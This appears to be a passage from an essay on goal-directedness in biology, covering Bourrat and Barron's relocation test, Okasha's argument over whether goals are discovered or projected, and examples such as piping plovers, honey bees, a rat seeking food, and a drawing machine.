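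Bourrat and Barron ask whether a living thing could maintain itself if someone moved it to a random place in its normal surroundings, and they deliberately leave open whether it represents its goal. A free-living cell usually could maintain itself, and so could a whole colony of honey bees. A human gene could not, because it needs a particular position among the cell's machinery. This test identifies candidates for having goals but not which goals they have, since Bourrat and Barron consider only survival and reproduction. They also warn that a goal explanation may be short and useful while leaving out important details of how the system works.

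### Found or projected

Okasha asks whether people discover goals in biology or project them onto nature. He suggests that people may class very different processes together only because each seems to aim at something. If so, biologists could stop talking about goals, or keep doing so because it is useful even when it isn't literally true.

He thinks the traditional class of goal-directed processes forms a real kind only if its members share something internal, most plausibly a representation of the goal. If no such representation can be found in all of them, he recommends giving up the idea that they form one kind. He says Nagel assumed the opposite. Nagel's position may have been less definite. He left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis, and *On Ernest Nagel on Teleology in Biology* argues that he also regarded teleological terms as remnants of thinking about nature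 in human terms.

Okasha accepts that inner representations cause much human behaviour, and sees no good reason to deny this of some other animals, so he does not conclude that every goal is a projection. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near their young, and they adjust the display to where the predator is and how it moves. Carolyn Ristau argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the predator away. Biologists may also say that a worker honey bee eats eggs laid by other workers because it wants the queen's offspring to survive instead, but Okasha thinks they are describing the behaviour's evolutionary function, since the bee is too simple for the explanation to be literally true.

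Projection would explain why people disagree about the ball in the bowl. It explains less well why goal attributions often lead to correct predictions. If an observer expects a rat to find a new way to food and it does, the observer's tendency to see purposes did not make the rat find it. The rat's varied routes and corrections are real even if the word "goal" adds a human comparison. A projectivist can accept this and say the comparison is still useful.

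When outcomes are lawfully tied, projection implies that the observer may choose which one counts as the goal. Someone who thinks about angles may say that a drawing machine is trying to make equal angles, while someone who thinks about arcs may say it is trying to make equal arcs, and neither need be mistaken about the machine. This answer works less well for the amateur geometer, who can think about angles regardless of what an observer prefers to say.
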